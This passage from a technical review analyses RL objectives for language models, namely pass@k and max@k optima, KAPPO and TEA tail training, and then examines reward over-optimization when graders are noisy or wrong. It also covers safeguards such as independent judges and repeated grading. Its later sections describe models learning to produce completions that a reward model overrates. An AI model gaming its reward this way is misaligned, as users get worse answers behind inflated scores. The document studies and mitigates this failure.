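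| Threshold fixed in advance | 1 | 27.1 | 183.4 ± 15.8 | 85.7% |

The new method clearly needs less fine-tuning, but it isn't clear that it raises the tail mean. Its best molecule had a reward of 5,059. The top tenth of one run's valid molecules contains about 170 molecules, so a single molecule with that reward would add about 30 points to the run's tail mean. The reported lead over mean-reward training is 16 points.

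A threshold fixed in advance also needs a fairly large $\beta$. The estimate of $t^*$ cannot exceed the highest reward in the stored sample, but with a small $\beta$ the true $t^*$ may be well above it. According to Wang and colleagues, an error of $\delta$ in the threshold shifts the target policy by a KL divergence of at most $2\delta/(\alpha\beta)$. With $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0.1$, as in the TEA experiments, an error of 0.1 points gives a bound of 8, which is too loose to guarantee almost anything about the policy.

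### The optimal policies for pass@k and max@k

Matrenok and colleagues prove that for any objective concave in the policy's probabilities, the optimal policy under a KL penalty is the reference model reweighted by $e^{A(y)/\beta}$. $A(y)$ is the rate at which the objective rises as completion $y$ becomes more probable, measured at the optimal policy. Apart from a constant, this rate is also the multiplier on the score function in the objective's policy gradient, so the earlier gradient formulas give the transformed rewards. The tail-shaped reward of Li and colleagues is also such a multiplier, but TEA re-estimates it from each group during training.

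For pass@k, the multiplier is $k(1-p)^{k-1}R$. The optimal policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\frac{k(1-p^*)^{k-1}R(y)}{\beta},$$

where $p^*$ is its own success probability. This is the mean-reward optimum with the reward multiplied by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$ or, equivalently, with the penalty divided by it. Comparing the odds of success before and after gives an equation for $p^*$:

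$$k(1-p^*)^{k-1} = \beta\log\frac{p^*(1-p_{\text{ref}})}{p_{\text{ref}}(1-p^*)}.$$

As $p^*$ rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so the equation has exactly one solution. The next table gives $p^*$ for $k=4$ and $\beta=0.5$.

| Success rate of the reference model | Mean-reward optimum | Pass@4 optimum | Reward multiplier | Effective penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 24.4% | 1.73 | 0.29 |
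| 10% | 45.1% | 39.5% | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 61.4% | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 90.1% | 0.004 | 128 |

Pass@4 training pushes harder than mean-reward training only on prompts where the final success rate is below 37%. It barely changes the policy on a prompt that starts at a 90% success rate. Matrenok and colleagues propose that this shift towards hard prompts is why pass@k training reduces sharpening, whatever the training algorithm.

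The explanation is incomplete. Every success rate also rises in the mean-reward column, because the optimum multiplies the odds of success by a number greater than 1. Pass@k therefore rises for every prompt and every $k$, and the untrained model could never overtake the trained one. In practice it often does, so the cause must be something the formula for the optimum leaves out, such as interference between prompts, unfinished training or a missing KL penalty.

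With rewards on a continuous scale, the max@k optimum reweights the reference model by $e^{S(R)/\beta}$, where

$$S(u) = k\int_{-\infty}^{u} F^*(v)^{k-1}\,dv$$

and $F^*(v)$ is the share of the optimal policy's completions with rewards of at most $v$. No single penalty per prompt can reproduce this, because the strength of the push depends on the completion's reward. A program can find the optimal policy by guessing the probability of the lowest reward, working upwards one reward at a time, and adjusting the guess until the probabilities add up to 1. In the five-reward example with $\beta=4$, the max@4 optimum gives rewards of 0 to 4 probabilities of 32.8%, 25.5%, 20.7%, 13.5% and 7.5%. It has no sharp threshold, so a reward of 2 becomes slightly more likely.

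The calculation needs the reference model's whole reward distribution for each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues avoid this by replacing each reward with its percentile among the reference model's completions. One curve, which depends only on $k$ and $\beta$, then converts percentiles into transformed rewards for every prompt. This changes the objective to the best percentile among $k$ completions, so a large lead in reward over the second-best completion counts no more than a narrow one.

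*InfAlign* contains an earlier result of this kind for how often a model's selected answer beats the reference model's. The result holds for any way of selecting or combining answers at deployment, including best-of-N. The transformed reward again depends on the optimal policy, and solving for both was infeasible for real models.

### KAPPO

Matrenok and colleagues turn the equivalence into a training method called KAPPO. Before training, it draws 30 completions per prompt from the reference model, estimates each prompt's success rate, solves for $p^*$ and stores the multiplier. It then trains the model using an existing mean-reward method with the rescaled reward or penalty.

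The main version builds on A\*PO, a method that samples one completion per prompt. Taking logarithms of the formula for the mean-reward optimum gives $\beta\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = R - \beta\log Z$, and A\*PO trains the model to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. Other versions build on GRPO-Z and on DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. When rewards are 0 and 1, GRPO-Z has to apply any multiplier shared by all of a prompt's completions after dividing by the group's standard deviation, because the division would otherwise cancel it.

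The mathematics experiments used OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained on the MATH problem set and tested on AIME 2026, a harder competition held after both starting models were finished. Mean-reward training gave its largest gains at small numbers of samples. KAPPO with $k$ of 2 or 4 usually gained less at pass@1 but overtook mean-reward training as the number of samples grew. The pattern was similar for programs graded by the share of tests passed, where the starting model caught up with the mean-reward versions given enough samples. The GRPO-Z version showed the same pattern without a KL penalty, a case the theory doesn't cover.

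KAPPO was also compared with PKPO on the hardest level of MATH problems. PKPO estimates the pass@k gradient directly from groups of completions.

| Training | OLMo pass@1 | OLMo pass@16 | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 81.8% | 23.9% | 77.8% |
| KAPPO, $k=2$ | 65.3% | 92.2% | 57.3% | 89.4% |
| PKPO, $k=2$ | 66.1% | 92.5% | 59.9% | 88.8% |
| KAPPO, $k=4$ | 64.5% | 92.5% | 57.2% | 88.3% |
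| PKPO, $k=4$ | 64.3% | 92.5% | 57.9% | 89.2% |

At the $k$ used in training, the two methods' scores were always within half a point of each other. This is a weak test of the equivalence, though, because changing $k$ from 2 to 4 hardly affected either method's scores. PKPO also used groups of only $k$ completions, the smallest possible size, at which its estimates are noisiest.

Over 1,000 updates, KAPPO sampled 128,000 completions, 50% fewer than PKPO at $k=2$ (256,000) and 75% fewer than at $k=4$ (512,000). These counts leave out the 225,000 completions that KAPPO drew from the reference model beforehand. With those included, a single KAPPO run used more completions than PKPO at $k=2$ and 31% fewer than at $k=4$. The advance sampling took half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run, and all runs with the same model and prompts can share it, so the method reduces sampling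 most when a developer plans several such runs.

#### Errors in the stored multipliers

Thirty completions are too few to measure low success rates. If the reference model solves a prompt 1% of the time, there is a 74% chance that all 30 completions fail, and KAPPO then gives the prompt the largest possible multiplier, $k$. With $k=4$ and $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is 4 if none of the 30 completions succeed and 0.36 if one does.

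The jump is far larger at the penalties that Matrenok and colleagues used with A\*PO, which ranged from 0.00025 to 0.001. At 0.0005, the multiplier falls from 4 for a prompt with no earlier successes to about 0.003 for a prompt with one, so a correct answer to the first earns more than a thousand times as much reward. In these runs, KAPPO may have worked more by strongly favouring problems that the reference model failed 30 times than by matching the pass@k optimum.

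### How far real runs are from the optimum

With penalties this small, the optimal policies for different values of $k$ are nearly indistinguishable in practice. At $\beta = 0.0005$, the mean-reward optimum almost always solves any prompt the reference model can solve at all. The pass@4 optimum has a success rate of 90% to 95% on prompts where the reference model's rate was between 1% and 90%. Both would have a nearly perfect pass@16. The trained models fell well short of that, so the measured differences between values of $k$ must come from the course of training or the limits of the model.

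The TEA experiments were even further from their optimum. Their rewards had a standard deviation of about 6, so if the rewards were Gaussian, the mean-reward optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise their average by $36/0.1 = 360$ points. The trained models' average rewards were all between −2 and 1. Comparing optimal policies therefore does little to explain why TEA scored higher than GRPO.

Two methods with the same optimum can also train the model differently. For a prompt that starts at a 10% success rate, with $k=4$ and $\beta=0.5$, direct pass@4 training begins with a multiplier of 2.9 and lowers it as the model improves, while KAPPO uses 0.89 throughout.

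The equivalence also does not help a model find good completions. The formulas assign the right probability to every completion, even those that training never samples, such as the faster programs that the mean-reward models missed when they learned to copy their input.

### Limited models and missing penalties

The formulas assume that the policy can be any distribution over completions, but a real model can represent only some distributions. Dymetman tested the effect of this limit on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The model could use only the second token to choose the third, so it couldn't represent the optimal policy.

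As $\beta$ approaches zero, the unrestricted optimum keeps all nine correct sequences in their original proportions. The restricted model instead put 97% of its probability on three sequences at $\beta=0.2$ and on a single one at $\beta=0.1$. The restriction was not the only cause of this collapse. Another model with the same restriction came almost twice as close to the ideal distribution, and training also collapsed at small $\beta$ when Dymetman removed the restriction.

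Without a KL penalty, there is no unique optimum to match. Every policy that always answers correctly has the same mean reward and the same pass@k, whether it uses one correct answer or thousands. Many recent training runs omit the penalty. In runs that include it, its form matters. In experiments by Shah and colleagues with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, training with GRPO's biased penalty was stable, but an unbiased penalty in the reward produced better models on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

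## What tail training does when the reward is wrong or noisy

The derivations so far treat the measured reward as the true goal. Real graders make errors, and a completion with a very high score is more likely than most to be overrated. Tail training and best-of-N selection both concentrate on these completions.

### How much of a high score is real

Suppose the measured reward is $R = T + E$, where $T$ is the completion's true quality and $E$ is the grader's error. For one prompt, let $T$ be normal with mean $a$ and standard deviation $s_T$, and let $E$ be independent of $T$ and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $s_E$. The average true quality of completions with measured reward $u$ is then

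$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid R = u] = a + \rho\,(u - a), \qquad \rho = \frac{s_T^2}{s_T^2 + s_E^2}.$$

Only a fraction $\rho$ of an apparent gain is real. If $s_T = s_E$, completions that score 4 points above average are really 2 points above average. This fraction is the same at every score, so the overrating, $(1-\rho)(u-a)$, grows with the score. The table uses $a = 0$ and $s_T = 1$.

| Error, $s_E$ | Real share, $\rho$ | Best quarter, measured | Best quarter, true | Best-of-128, measured | Best-of-128, true |
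|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.42 | 1.14 | 2.90 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.80 | 0.90 | 3.66 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 20% | 2.84 | 0.57 | 5.79 | 1.16 |

With $s_E = 1$, the grader gets the overall average right but overrates the best quarter by 0.9 points and the best of 128 by 1.8.

A fixed discount does limited harm. True quality still rises with $N$, and if training doesn't change how score relates to quality, the method with the highest measured best-of-N reward also has the highest true quality.

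### Erratic grading widens the tail

Training can also change that relation by shifting the model towards completions that are harder to grade. Suppose the model can answer in a plain style or an elaborate one. True quality has the same distribution in both, but the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for plain answers and 2 for elaborate ones. The average measured reward is 0 for both styles. Switching from plain to elaborate answers doubles the measured best-of-128 reward, from 2.9 to 5.8, but halves the true quality of the selected answer, from 2.3 to 1.2.

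The tail-scale term causes about half of this problem. At $\alpha = 0.25$ and $N = 128$, each extra unit of spread in measured reward raises TEA's objective by 2.59, of which 1.27 comes from the tail mean and 1.32 from the tail scale. Training on the tail mean alone therefore reduces the problem by about half but doesn't remove it.

### Random grades and repeatable errors

Best-of-N works because the policy's randomness makes some completions better than others, and the system can keep the best one. Randomness in the grader or the environment can also raise a completion's score, but it doesn't make the completion any better for the user. For example, a language-model judge may give the same answer a 6 and then an 8, and a program may run quickly once because the machine was idle.

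Mean-reward training averages out grading errors that are drawn fresh each time with mean zero. For such errors $\mathbb{E}[E\,S] = 0$, so they make the gradient estimate less precise but don't bias it.

Tail-mean training gives a completion of true quality $t$ an expected weight of $\mathbb{E}[\max(t + E - r, 0)]/\alpha$. If the noise has the same spread for every completion, this weight still rises with $t$, so noise weakens the preference for better completions but doesn't reverse it. This is consistent with the formula-search experiments of Petersen and colleagues, where the risk-seeking gradient's success rate held steady under random reward noise.

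The update is biased when some completions have noisier rewards than others. Suppose two completions both have a true reward one point below the threshold, and $\alpha = 0.25$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second, their expected weights are 0.017 and 1.6, a difference of more than 90 times.

A reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time, so averaging repeated scores can't remove its errors. Any training method can teach the language model to produce completions that the reward model overrates.

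### When more selection lowers quality

Under the Gaussian model, true quality keeps rising with $N$, only more slowly than the score. In practice, true quality sometimes falls, which researchers call *over-optimization* or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained other reward models on its labels, then optimized against those. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and later fell.

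Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show which errors can cause a fall. They plot average true quality against score percentile, and prove that best-of-N quality can decline only if this curve turns downward somewhere. If true quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it, the outcome depends on the shape of the error distribution:

- With Gaussian errors, quality rises towards its maximum as $N$ grows.
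- With errors whose tails shrink exponentially, quality levels off above the average.
- With heavy-tailed errors, such as a Pareto distribution, quality eventually returns to that of a random completion, because an extreme score then says almost nothing about quality.

Even Gaussian errors can push quality *below* that of a random completion if their spread is largest for bad completions. Yano and colleagues give a formula for a similar case, in which correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones have a wider spread. If the mean scores are $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and the standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one after roughly $n^*$ samples, where

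$$\ln n^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

With a mean advantage of 1 and $\sigma_c = 1$, this happens at about 23 samples if $\sigma_w = 1.4$, but at about 270,000 if $\sigma_w = 1.2$. Small differences in spread therefore determine whether over-optimization matters at realistic values of $N$. The six reward models in their tests often showed this wider spread, and one of the six supplied TEA's training rewards.

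The measured damage from a wrong or noisy reward ranges from none to severe. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a learned reward model to select answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose the best of 512 answers. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

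Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all on one programming benchmark, where selecting with the reward model InternLM2-7B lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points compared with picking at random. With only 32 responses, the test can't show what would happen at best-of-128.

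These studies held the policy fixed and varied the amount of selection, so they are indirect evidence about tail training. Still, if a system uses the same reward model both to train on the upper tail and to pick the best of 128 samples, it selects for that model's errors twice.

### Errors among the best responses

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that over-optimization comes mainly from errors in ranking the best responses. They express both true quality and measured reward as percentiles of the starting model's responses, and assume that training reaches the mean-reward optimum, which reweights each response by $e^{R/\beta}$. Under these assumptions, a wrong ranking changes which responses the policy moves towards, but not how far it moves. The exponential puts most of the weight on the responses with the highest measured rewards.

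Their formula gives these win rates against the starting model's responses. In the last two rows, the grader ranks half of the responses in exactly the reverse order and the rest correctly.

| Grader | KL divergence 0.65 | KL divergence 1.3 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81% | 90% | 100% |
| Worst half reversed | 79% | 90% | 100% |
| Best half reversed | 63% | 60% | 50% |

Reward errors among the worst responses soon stop mattering, but when the errors are among the best responses, the win rate peaks at about 63% and then falls back to chance.

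Zhang and colleagues address this with a more discriminating grader. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 writes a *rubric*, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. GPT-4.1 then compares two high-scoring responses from stronger models and adds criteria that tell them apart. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on these rewards with the original GRPO algorithm. The table shows win rates against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, as judged by GPT-4.1. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with the judge on which of two responses was better, counting ties as disagreements.

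| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance | Agreement, strong responses | Agreement, weak responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with 1 good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with 1 excellent pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with 4 excellent pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
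| The same, from more varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

In longer runs on health and finance prompts, models trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while the most refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training.

The comparison between one good pair and one excellent pair supports the theory best. The excellent pair improved agreement on strong responses, slightly reduced it on weak ones, and produced the better model in all three areas. The bottom two rows fit the theory less well because the best models came from rubrics with slightly lower agreement on strong responses. Another weakness is that GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, although scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts.

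Rubrics would need many criteria to work with TEA, which gives no update when the best responses all tie.

### The independent judge's verdict on TEA

To check TEA's results without the training reward model, Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-v4 Pro as a judge. For each of 250 prompts, they gave it the best-of-N responses from TEA and another method in random order, and it chose the better one. The table compares its choices with the reward model's at best-of-128.

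| TEA against | Reward model preferred TEA | Judge preferred TEA |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, main experiment | 78.4% | 60.8% |
| Best of the five rivals | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| GRPO-Z | 62.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO, Qwen3-4B | 72.8% | 57.6% |
| GRPO, helpful dialogues | 67.2% | 59.6% |
| GRPO, Qwen3-8B reward model | 58.8% | 63.2% |

Across all settings and values of $N$, the judge preferred TEA to GRPO in 55% to 64% of comparisons. This is good evidence that TEA's gain over GRPO isn't only an artefact of the reward model. In the main experiment, the preference held at larger $N$, with 56% at best-of-256 and 58% at best-of-512.

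The evidence that targeting the tail helps is much weaker. Against GRPO-Z, the better control, TEA won 136 comparisons and lost 114. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly a fifth of the time.

The smaller margins aren't enough to show that TEA exploited the reward model, because random errors by the judge would also shrink them. Suppose the reward model were always right and the judge agreed with it 75% of the time. A true win rate of 78% would then appear as about 64%, and one of 63% as about 56%, close to the judge's figures. To separate judge noise from over-optimization, we would need to know how often the judge and the reward model agree on the untrained model's responses. Li and colleagues also don't compare either method with the untrained model or report human ratings, so their check doesn't measure how much either method improved on it.

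### Mean-reward training exploits errors too

The usual reply to these worries is that mean-reward training has the same problem. All the declines in *Chasing the Tail* happened under mean-reward training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses exact calculations to compare training and selection in a toy problem with five possible outputs, where the grader overrates two rare, bad ones. As optimization got stronger, true reward under the optimal policy for mean reward with an entropy bonus rose from 0.31 to 0.67, then fell to 0.40. Under best-of-N selection, it reached 0.68, then fell towards 0.10.

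Mean-reward training can also drift towards erratically graded answers when the grading errors are repeatable. If a model starts out using the plain and elaborate styles equally often, the mean-reward optimum at $\beta = 1$ uses the elaborate style 6.5 times as often as the plain one, because more of the elaborate answers have very high scores. The two methods differ in that mean-reward training is unaffected by zero-mean noise that is redrawn at each grading, and tail training puts more weight on the top scores at the same KL penalty.

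A fair test would compare the true quality of tail-trained and mean-trained models at equal KL divergence from the starting model, but no published experiment seems to do this. Theory covers only the simple Gaussian case, where a fixed share of every gain in measured reward is a gain in true quality. In that case, at a given divergence, the mean-reward optimum gives the best single answers, while a policy trained for best-of-N gives the best answers when one is selected from N samples. If the grader's ranking breaks down among the top few percent, we expect tail training to suffer more, but we don't know how much more.

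### Practical safeguards

The most useful safeguard is a second grader that plays no part in training. Developers can use it to choose the checkpoint and the number of completions to draw. Li and colleagues chose checkpoints with the training reward model, which can't reveal its own errors. With a few hundred labelled prompts, a developer can also check whether the top-scoring responses are really better than average. When Gui and colleagues used half of their data to set a limit on $N$, accuracy on the other half rose by an average of 9 percentage points in the six combinations with a faulty top eighth. A standard measure of how well the reward model ranks responses was about as good as their tail measure at predicting where a limit would help.

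Repeated grading reduces random errors in the grades. With $s_T = s_E = 1$, averaging four independent grades raises the share of a gain that is real from 50% to 80%, and the true quality of the top-graded of 128 samples from 1.83 to 2.32. Another version needs fewer grades. It grades everything once, regrades only the best quarter, and computes the weights from the new grades, so that a lucky first grade doesn't count twice. Neither version helps with repeatable errors. Reducing those requires graders that make different mistakes.

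Raising $\alpha$ protects tail-mean training from erratic grading more than it protects TEA. With the same error model, the grader overrates the tail mean by 1.24 points at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.90 at 0.25 and 0.56 at 0.5. TEA extrapolates from the tail to the same best-of-N target at every $\alpha$, so its objective stays equally sensitive to erratic grading. In a group of 64, raising $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.4 reduces TEA's weight on an extreme outlier by only about 15%. Lowering the target $N$ reduces TEA's dependence on spread more directly.

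A stronger KL penalty limits how far the model can exploit errors in the reward, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so stopping training earlier would have worked as well. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can satisfy a KL penalty and reach arbitrarily high measured reward while being no more useful than the original model. This can't happen with light-tailed errors, the kind the paper's measurements suggest.

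How much divergence to allow depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the gain in true reward that grows with $\sqrt{\min(K, \log M)}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence and $M$ is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Past $K \approx \log M$, further optimization mostly exploits the reward model's errors. More comparisons raise the limit slowly, and going from 600 to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. In their experiments, the same curve fitted best-of-N selection and the mean-reward optimum almost equally well. A developer who uses $K \approx \log M$ as a stopping point with TEA should measure the divergence directly, because TEA's larger advantages weaken the effect of any given $\beta$.

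Yu and colleagues lower the scores of unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. With this correction, best-of-512 accuracy on GSM8K was 81.1%, compared with 71.5% without it. Tail training could use the same correction, but it would also penalize responses that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.
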